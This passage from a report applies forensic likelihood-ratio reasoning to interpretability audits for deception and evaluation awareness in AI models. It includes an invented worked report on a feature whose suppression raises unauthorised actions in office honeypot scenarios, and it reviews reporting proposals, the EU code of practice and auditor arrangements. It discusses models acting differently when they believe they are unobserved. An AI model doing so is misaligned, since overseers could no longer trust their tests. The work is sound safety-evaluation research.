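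An auditor could make the same mistake with a deception feature. Suppose planted lies usually activate it on dozens of tokens, but it is active on only two tokens of the suspicious transcript. The auditor should ask how probable two active tokens would be if the model was deceiving someone and if it wasn't. Reporting only that the feature was active would hide that a real lie should have activated it on more tokens.

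ENFSI also excludes some common kinds of statement from evaluative conclusions. An examiner who reports that injuries are "consistent with" a hammer offers an explanation without weighing it against another. Significance tests can describe findings but not their strength as evidence, because a p-value concerns only one proposition and leaves out how probable the finding is under the alternative. If a feature's score would occur in 5% of null models and 10% of networks with the feature, the likelihood ratio is only 2.

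The Netherlands Forensic Institute has used likelihood ratios throughout its work since 2010, according to its *European guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science* (2015). Likelihood ratios are now also part of a voluntary international standard, ISO 21043-4 (NIST, *ISO 21043 Standards*). ISO (2025) says the standard covers opinions based on human judgement and on statistical models.

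The standard also makes an exception that lets an examiner state a categorical opinion, such as that a bullet came from a particular gun, if the examiner judges that the findings would be impossible under any alternative. Kotsoglou and Biedermann (2026), in *The Trojan Horse of ‘Impossibility’*, argue that this brings back the certainty that likelihood ratios were meant to replace. Such an opinion amounts to setting the bottom of the ratio, the probability of the findings under the alternative, to zero, although the examiner has not compared the bullet with every other gun. Finding a feature inactive in 300 honest transcripts doesn't justify setting that probability to zero either, because by the rule of three the feature could still be active in 1% of honest transcripts.

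### What a ratio of 90 means

Suppose a feature is active in 90% of transcripts that contain deception and in 1% of those that don't. The likelihood ratio for an active feature is 0.90/0.01, or 90. If one transcript in 1,000 contains deception, 100,000 transcripts would divide like this:

| | Feature active | Feature inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No deception | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
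| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 transcripts with an active feature contain deception, or about 8%. An active feature raises the probability of deception from 0.1% to 8%, but most of the transcripts it flags contain none.

The same calculation is shorter with odds, which compare the probability that something is true with the probability that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × LR.

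The odds before are 1 to 999. Multiplying by 90 gives 90 to 999, which is again about 8%. The odds before the evidence are called the prior odds, and they make a large difference:

| Transcripts with deception | Probability of deception when the feature is active |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% |
| 1 in 100 | 48% |
| 1 in 10 | 91% |

Forensic examiners leave the prior probability of each proposition to the court, because it depends on alibis, witnesses and other evidence outside their expertise. They report how probable the findings would be if each proposition were true, not how probable each proposition is given the findings. Confusing the two is called transposing the conditional.

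Even official sources make this mistake. An earlier FBI fingerprint study had a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which the National Institute of Justice, a US research agency, explains as one error in every 1,000 declared matches. But the rate means one error in every 1,000 pairs of prints from different fingers. For the newer study, the response counts in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025* (To and Cuellar, 2026) imply about 23 false matches and 1,772 correct ones. So about 1.3% of declared matches were wrong, roughly six times the false-positive rate of 0.2%.

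The division of labour is less clear in an AI audit. A regulator has no equivalent of an alibi to weigh, and the auditor may know more than anyone else about how common deception is, but the auditor's estimate may still be little more than a guess. Reporting the likelihood ratio separately, along with the probability it gives under several priors, lets readers see how much the conclusion depends on that guess.

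### Putting the ratio into words

Many laboratories translate likelihood ratios into phrases. The first two columns below follow ENFSI's example of a scale. The third shows the probability of deception at the top of each range, if one transcript in 1,000 contains it:

| Likelihood ratio | Support for the first proposition | Probability of deception |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 10 | Weak | 1% |
| 10 to 100 | Moderate | 9% |
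| 100 to 1,000 | Moderately strong | 50% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Strong | 91% |
| 10,000 to 1,000,000 | Very strong | 99.9% |
| Over 1,000,000 | Extremely strong | Over 99.9% |

The deception feature's ratio of 90 counts as "moderate support". Someone who reads this as "the model was probably deceiving" would be wrong about 11 times out of 12. Clinical reviewers' scales make this mistake easy, because a reviewer who writes that a drug "probably" reduces a risk is rating the conclusion itself, not just one piece of evidence for it.

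ENFSI warns that readers may also make the opposite mistake of taking "weak support" for one proposition as support for the other. The phrase means that the findings are up to ten times more probable under the first proposition. Naming both propositions in the sentence helps. For example, an auditor could write, "This reading is 90 times more probable if the model was lying to the user than if it was answering honestly."

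A scale also hides differences within a category. Ratios of 1,001 and 9,999 both count as strong, while 999 falls into the category below. ENFSI acknowledges this and requires examiners to choose the phrase from the ratio, not the reverse, and to indicate the ratio's order of magnitude. It isn't yet clear which format lay readers understand best, so an auditor has good reason to give both the number and the words.

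### What the examiner knows in advance

Examiners' expectations can change what they see. PCAST cites an international committee's finding that confirmation bias contributed to a false fingerprint match and a wrongful detention after a terrorist bombing in Spain. FBI scientists found that examiners often revised the features they had marked in a crime-scene print after looking at a similar print from a known person. Irrelevant facts about a case can also influence examiners' judgement, which is called **contextual bias**.

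PCAST recommends that examiners finish and document their analysis of the crime-scene print before looking at any known person's print, and that they record any later changes separately. It also recommends that laboratories keep potentially biasing information from examiners.

Someone who labels features faces similar pressures. A person who knows that a feature came from a search for deception may notice the lies in its top texts and overlook that they are all dialogue. A staged procedure could work like this:

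1. Show the labeller the texts without revealing how the team found the feature, and mix in some sets of random texts.
2. Have the labeller write a label and predict which new texts will activate the feature.
3. Reveal the steering results and the team's hypothesis, and record any change to the label.

The random sets in the first step measure false alarms, as they did for Bolukbasi and colleagues.

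Language models make blinding easier in one respect, because researchers can give the same model the same texts in two separate sessions, once with a hint about the hypothesis and once without. Suppose the model labels 40 of 200 features "deception" when the prompt mentions a search for deception, and only 10 when it doesn't. The difference directly measures the bias from the hint, which is very hard to do with one human examiner, who can't forget the hypothesis.

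The order in which a model receives the evidence also matters. In Anthropic's review of Mythos 5.1, the investigator read transcripts with the help of explanations of their activations. An ambiguous explanation may seem to describe a lie once the reader knows that the model wrote something false. The investigator could instead interpret the explanations for a mixture of flagged and unflagged transcripts before reading the transcripts.

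Complete blinding would withhold information that examiners need. ENFSI expects them to know facts that affect how probable the findings are, such as how long after an incident the evidence was collected. Likewise, an auditor needs to know whether a transcript is fiction, but doesn't need to know that colleagues already suspect the model.

### Objections to likelihood ratios

One common objection is that the numbers look more precise than they are. The feature's 1% false-positive rate might come from 3 activations in 300 honest transcripts, which has an exact 95% interval of about 0.2% to 2.9%. Even if the 90% detection rate were known with certainty, the likelihood ratio could be from about 31 to over 400. With a prior of 1 in 1,000, the probability of deception would range from 3% to 30%.

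Forensic scientists disagree about how to respond. *What should a forensic practitioner's likelihood ratio be?* treats the ratio as an estimate of a true but unknown value, which examiners should calculate from data and report with its precision. ENFSI also permits ratios based on an examiner's documented experience, and suggests checking how much the result changes under different assumptions. The first approach seems better for AI audits, because auditors can generate thousands of test transcripts but have little experience of real deception. *A guide to ISO 21043 forensic sciences* (Morrison, Elliot and colleagues, 2025) similarly favours methods calibrated and tested under casework conditions.

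The ratio also depends on the alternative. If the feature is active in 60% of honest transcripts that contain fiction about liars, the ratio falls from 90 to 1.5 when those transcripts are the alternative. If the alternative is 95% ordinary conversations and 5% fiction, the ratio is about 23. Each figure is correct for its own alternative, so readers can't interpret a ratio if the report leaves the alternative out.

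A large ratio can't show that either proposition is true, because it compares only the two that the examiner chose. A feature for false statements might strongly favour "the model lied" over "the model answered correctly" when the model made a mistake. Reporting a ratio for each serious rival explanation reduces this risk, but can't remove it if the auditor hasn't thought of the right one.

Finally, people may combine ratios as if each piece of evidence were independent. Suppose two features each have a ratio of 90 and both are active. If their errors are unrelated, the combined ratio is 90 × 90, or 8,100, which would raise a prior probability of deception of 1 in 1,000 to 89%. But two features from the same activations may well respond to the same misleading detail. If half of the first feature's false alarms also activate the second, both will be active in 0.5% of honest transcripts instead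 of 0.01%. The combined ratio falls to 0.81/0.005, or 162, and the probability of deception is only 14%. Auditors can avoid assuming independence by counting how often both features are active together in transcripts they already know to be honest or deceptive.

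## What should a report state, and who could require it?

Clinical and forensic standards must be adapted somewhat before they can apply to neural networks. Several groups of interpretability researchers have instead written proposals for their own field. These proposals overlap only partly because each group set out to fix a different fault.

### Four proposals

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues treat an explanation as a simplified model that should predict the answers to questions about the network. One question might be whether the network still refuses a certain request after researchers remove a certain direction. The explanation's error is

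L(e) = E[D(q(N), e(q))],

where q(N) is the network's actual answer to question q, e(q) is the answer that the explanation predicts, D is the size of the mismatch, and E is the average over all the questions of interest.

Suppose researchers' explanation is that a single direction controls a model's refusals, so removing it should stop them all. If the model still refuses 30 of 100 harmful requests, the error is 30%. Méloux and colleagues use the term "residual risk" for the lowest error that any explanation of the permitted form can reach. If no single direction brings the error below 30%, the researchers probably need more than one direction.

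Under this proposal, authors would:

- describe the behaviour, the inputs, the permitted explanations and the way they score them
- report the residual risk
- report every explanation that fits the evidence equally well, if there is more than one
- show how much the result varies with seeds, datasets and analysis choices
- compare the result with null models
- state whether the claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic, and which alternatives remain

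Authors can leave out the notation. They can also choose questions that favour their explanation, as long as they disclose the choice. But asking fewer questions can't help single out one explanation, because any explanation that answers the full set correctly also answers every smaller set correctly, and more rival explanations may fit the smaller set.

Lin and Liu borrow from econometrics, where authors who claim that one thing causes another also state the conditions under which their data would show it. They propose five rules:

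1. State in the abstract whether the claim is about causes or only about association.
2. If it is about causes, name the strategy that supports it, such as activation patching.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, test it, show how the conclusions would change if it failed, or state what finding would count against it.
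5. Discuss how the conclusions would change if key assumptions failed.

They apply the rules to a well-known 2023 study of how GPT-2 Small picks the right name in a sentence about two people. The rules would have required the study to state its assumptions that the circuit contains every pathway for the task, that patching doesn't activate a parallel pathway, and that the score captures the behaviour the researchers care about. Makelov and colleagues later showed how the second assumption can fail. The fourth rule is weaker than it looks because researchers can satisfy it by describing a possible refutation without running any test.

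Van der Ben and colleagues cover only automated interpretability scores, but in more detail. Their checklist has five entries: the text corpus, the method for selecting example texts, the number of independent draws, the explaining model and its version, and at least one measure of stability. To measure stability, a team repeats the scoring with several random draws of example texts. The intraclass correlation should be at least 0.5, and the lists of top features from different draws should overlap at least twice as much as random lists would. Comparing the wording of the descriptions cannot replace these measures, because the wording stayed similar even when the scores changed a lot.

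The threshold for overlap is very lenient. Two top-ten lists drawn from 250 features, about the number in Van der Ben and colleagues' experiments, pass if they share just one feature, because random lists share only about 0.4 on average. The researchers present the thresholds as a minimum, not as proof that the scores are valid. Their checklist has no entry for the model that does the scoring, although they acknowledge that this model can affect the results.

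Lan and colleagues focus more on what happens after publication. They want a public platform where researchers can post replications, failed attempts and criticisms of particular plots, and revise them at any time. As an example, they cite a researcher who rechecked the GPT-2 name circuit with another method and recovered only a fraction of the original effect. That result appeared in a comment on the forum LessWrong, where readers of the paper could easily miss it. The platform would also track the assumptions behind each claim and alert the claim's followers if one turned out to be false. Users would gradually turn recurring criticisms into guidelines. The platform depends on people taking part, and they have not yet gathered any users.

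| What readers would learn | Méloux and colleagues | Lin and Liu | Van der Ben and colleagues | Lan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of claim | Required | Required in the abstract | No | No |
| Null models | Required | No | No | Suggested |
| Uncertainty | Required | Only about assumptions | Required for scores | No |
| Assumptions or rival explanations | Required | Required | No | Tracked on the platform |
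| Number of features searched | No | No | No | Suggests reporting negative cases |
| Detection rate | No | No | No | Suggests checking the recall of SAE features |
| Later corrections | No | No | No | Main purpose |

None of the four requires a team to state how many features it searched or how often its method finds a planted case.

### A worked report

The report below adds those two items to the ones in the proposals. It concerns an SAE feature, F, in a fictional model. The scenarios are honeypots set in an office. **Every number is invented.**

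| Item | Full report (invented numbers) | Overstated version |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Interventional: suppressing F makes the model take unauthorised actions more often in these scenarios | "We found the model's evaluation-awareness feature" |
| Search | The team ranked 65,536 features at one layer by how well they predicted written comments about tests. It steered with the top eight on 100 scenarios, and three had an effect. It chose F, fixed the steering strength, and then used 400 new scenarios | Not mentioned |
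| Result | Unauthorised actions in 32 of 400 scenarios with F suppressed (8%) and 8 of 400 without (2%) | "Misbehaviour quadrupled" |
| Interval | The difference is 6 percentage points (95% interval 3.5 to 8.5). This covers the choice of scenarios and the randomness of responses, but not the SAE's training seed. Two of three retrained SAEs had a matching feature, with effects of 4 and 7 points | "p < 0.001" |
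| Null result | Suppressing each of 99 random features equally strongly changed the rate by −1 to 2 points (p = 0.01) | "Random features had no effect" |
| Tested range | English office tasks of up to 20 steps. At higher steering strengths, more than 10% of responses were incoherent. The team did not test coding or other languages | "Hundreds of realistic scenarios" |
| Rivals excluded | General disruption, and the word "test", which barely affected F in 60 minimal pairs | "Controls rule out other explanations" |
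| Rivals left open | F may represent suspicion in general. With F suppressed, the model missed 11 of 100 forged invoices in ordinary tasks, compared with 4 without | Not mentioned |
| Detection rate | The team trained a copy of the model to treat some scenarios as tests. F was active in 41 of 50 of these (82%, interval 69% to 91%) and in 10 of 200 others (5%, interval 2% to 9%) | "F detects evaluation awareness with 92% accuracy" |
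| Conclusion | "This model may behave somewhat worse at work than in our tests, because it broke the rules in 8% of office simulations instead of 2% when we suppressed a feature that may help it recognise tests" | "The model behaves well only because it knows it is being tested" |

The team calculated the interval from 400 scenarios, each run with and without F suppressed. Suppressing F led to an unauthorised action in 26 scenarios that otherwise had none, and prevented an unauthorised action in two others. The difference is 24/400, or 6 percentage points, and its standard error is √(26 + 2 − 24²/400)/400, or about 1.3 percentage points.

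Most of the numbers in the overstated version are correct. An increase from 2% to 8% is fourfold, and F was right in 231 of the 250 scenarios used to measure detection, or 92%. But a detector that never reported a test would have been right in 200 of them, or 80%. The final sentence is wrong, since the model followed the rules in 368 of the 400 scenarios even with F suppressed.

A lab might be most tempted to leave out the result on forged invoices. The difference between 4 and 11 could be due to chance, so it doesn't show that F represents suspicion. But if F does represent suspicion, the model with F suppressed may be more gullible than the one customers use, and the 8% would exaggerate how badly the customers' model behaves at work.

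### Would such rules do more harm than good?

Méloux and colleagues argue that their recommendations need not take much compute, since the bootstrap can reuse saved activations and many null models need no retraining. This is true of probes, but in the worked report each random feature needs its own 400 simulated tasks. The 99 random features therefore take 39,600 runs, compared with 800 for F itself. With 19 random features, the team would need only 7,600 runs and could still reach p = 0.05. Retraining the SAE and planting awareness in a copy of the model would also take extra compute. A small academic team could reasonably skip both and say so, but a large lab that bases a safety claim on the result has less justification for skipping them.

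Some researchers think it is too early for standards. Lin and Liu reply that they only ask authors to write down assumptions their experiments already rely on. Lan and colleagues want minimal guidelines that stay open to revision, and they advise against trusting an auditing system before people have tested it in practice. Rules that require disclosure seem safer for now than rules that set a passing score, because readers will still want to know how much two lists of features overlap even if the field later abandons the current threshold.

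Published criticism might also improve practice without a formal rule. In Lin and Liu's sample of 30 papers, all six on SAEs treated a validation score as support for a causal claim, but only two of the seven on activation patching did, by the lower of the study's two counts. Lin and Liu suggest that well-known papers on the failures of patching had made authors more careful. The groups are small, so this is weak evidence.

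A harder problem is that authors may fill in a checklist without thinking. Lin and Liu want guidance that helps reviewers tell real assumptions and tests from boilerplate, but the low agreement between their coders suggests this is difficult. Lin and Liu take the disagreement as a sign that current papers are unclear and need a dedicated section. Reviewers could easily check that such a section exists, but they might disagree just as much about its quality. In medicine, sending authors a reporting checklist had at most a modest effect. Questions with numerical answers, such as how many features a team searched, leave less room for boilerplate.

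Rules could also slow exploratory work. Méloux and colleagues exempt research meant to generate hypotheses, and Lin and Liu's rules apply only to papers that use causal language. These exemptions are sensible, but a team could call its work exploratory in the methods section and still write in the abstract that the model "represents" deception. A team that claims the exemption should avoid verbs like this throughout the paper.

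Labs that say they can't reveal how their models work could still publish most of the worked report, which consists of counts, rates and intervals and doesn't include the model's weights, the feature's direction or the prompts. Labs have a better reason to keep their test scenarios secret, because a later model might be trained on them. They could show these scenarios to an auditor or regulator without publishing them.

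### Is usefulness enough?

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team set out a pragmatic approach in which researchers measure progress on concrete tasks. Taken to its extreme, this view would make most of the worked report unnecessary, because a feature that proved useful for a task would need no further support.

Lan and colleagues answer that someone still has to define what counts as doing the job and check that the benchmark resembles real use. Méloux and colleagues are pragmatists themselves, but they point out that a usefulness test with no null model or measure of uncertainty can also produce a spurious "dead salmon" result. Lin and Liu would exempt engineers from their rules if they describe what a tool does and make no causal claim.

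The pragmatic view is strongest when researchers can measure the outcome directly. If a probe catches more planted sabotage than a text-only monitor, with no more false alarms, a lab has a good reason to use the probe, whatever it represents. The lab would still need error bars and realistic tests, but it could list fewer rival explanations.

Evaluation awareness is a harder case because the lab wants to know how the model behaves when it doesn't think anyone is testing it, and any scenario built to measure this is itself a test. The lab could compare its predictions with records of real use, but serious misbehaviour may be too rare there to settle the question. Until the lab has better evidence, it has to rely partly on an account of what the feature represents, so the rival explanations matter.

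### Conferences

The NeurIPS checklist includes a question about what error bars cover, but none about null models or rival explanations. Lin and Liu propose five rules and want three leading conferences, NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML, to add them to their submission checklists.

This would apply directly to claims about a model's internals, but only in papers submitted to these conferences. Labs publish system cards themselves, but a conference could still influence those cards indirectly, because many people who write them also write papers.

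### The EU code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives companies one way to comply with the EU AI Act. The European Commission says the code's safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies can instead show compliance in other ways, and the Commission's powers to request information, gain access to models or recall them began on 2 August 2026.

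Companies that sign the code commit to evaluating their models with "high scientific and technical rigour", in the words of the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the text. Several provisions correspond to items in the worked report:

| Item | Closest provision in the code |
|---|---|
| Search | Companies report "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks" |
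| Interval | "large enough sample sizes", and measures of statistical significance and power |
| Null result | None that mentions null models |
| Tested range | Documentation of how the test environment "diverges from the real-world context" |
| Rival explanations | "controlling for confounding variables and mitigating spurious correlation" |
| Detection rate | None, although model organisms are one suggested way to evaluate a model |
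| Conclusion | The foreseeable conditions under which the company's safety justification "would no longer hold" |

The provisions on intervals, tested range and rival explanations are examples of how a company may show rigour, so it could choose other ways. The code also exempts the lighter tests that companies run periodically during a model's development. Monitoring activations during training, as Anthropic did for Claude Mythos Preview, might fall under that exemption.

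The code doesn't mention claims about internal representations, and none of its example evaluation methods necessarily involves looking inside a model, but its definition of an evaluation is broad enough to include methods that do. Under the code, evaluation teams should have "access to model activations" where appropriate, and a model's "ability to know if it is being evaluated" is listed as a possible source of risk. If a lab used the finding about F to justify releasing a model, it would probably have to meet the standard of rigour. If the lab didn't rely on the finding, regulators would have less reason under the code to ask about it.

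The public might see little of this evidence. Companies send their full reports to the EU's AI Office but publish a summary only if publication is needed to assess or reduce the risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information from it. The AI Office receives at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation and can ask for more. Random samples would help it notice if a lab had shown only its most striking examples. To check a claim about a feature, it would also need the feature's readings on those samples.

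### Guidance from standards bodies

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published guidance on the statistics of AI evaluations. According to *New Report*, NIST's announcement of one publication, common ways of analysing benchmarks may "rely on implicit assumptions", "conflate different notions of system performance" or "fail to accurately quantify uncertainty".

All three faults also occur in interpretability, but the guidance is about benchmark scores. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, recommend stating the statistical model and using it to estimate how much variation comes from each source. Interpretability researchers can use the same method, as van der Ben and colleagues did when they separated the effect of example texts from that of SAE architecture. An interval from such a model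 would still not show whether F represents evaluation awareness or suspicion.

NIST has also drafted voluntary practices for automated benchmark evaluations. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes their three stages as choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluations, and analysing and reporting the results. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, also mostly covers capability tests. The NIST and NAAIMES documents could improve the behavioural half of the worked report, such as the rates of unauthorised actions, but they don't cover the claim about the feature.

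### Outside auditors

Six US companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* names them as SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) says each company must also form an internal team, and that both the team and the auditor are to monitor the safety of the company's models. There is no penalty for missing the deadline. The news site Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), calls the accord "nonbinding".

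An auditor's job of monitoring the safety of models could include checking claims about activations, but that description doesn't require the auditor to check them or to report the results in a particular form. Much will depend on the auditor's contracts. An auditor could ask for the number of features searched, the null results and the detection rate before relying on a lab's finding. To check these, the auditor would need access to activations or at least the right to choose which tests the lab runs.

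Auditors' independence also matters because the companies hire them. The EU code requires independent external evaluators to have "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company. An auditor that earned most of its income from one company would probably not qualify, even if its methods were excellent.

The companies have also set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Those standards are an early opportunity to introduce reporting rules. For example, a lab that tells its auditor it "found no sign" of deception or evaluation awareness could be required to state how often the same method, at the same threshold, finds planted cases.
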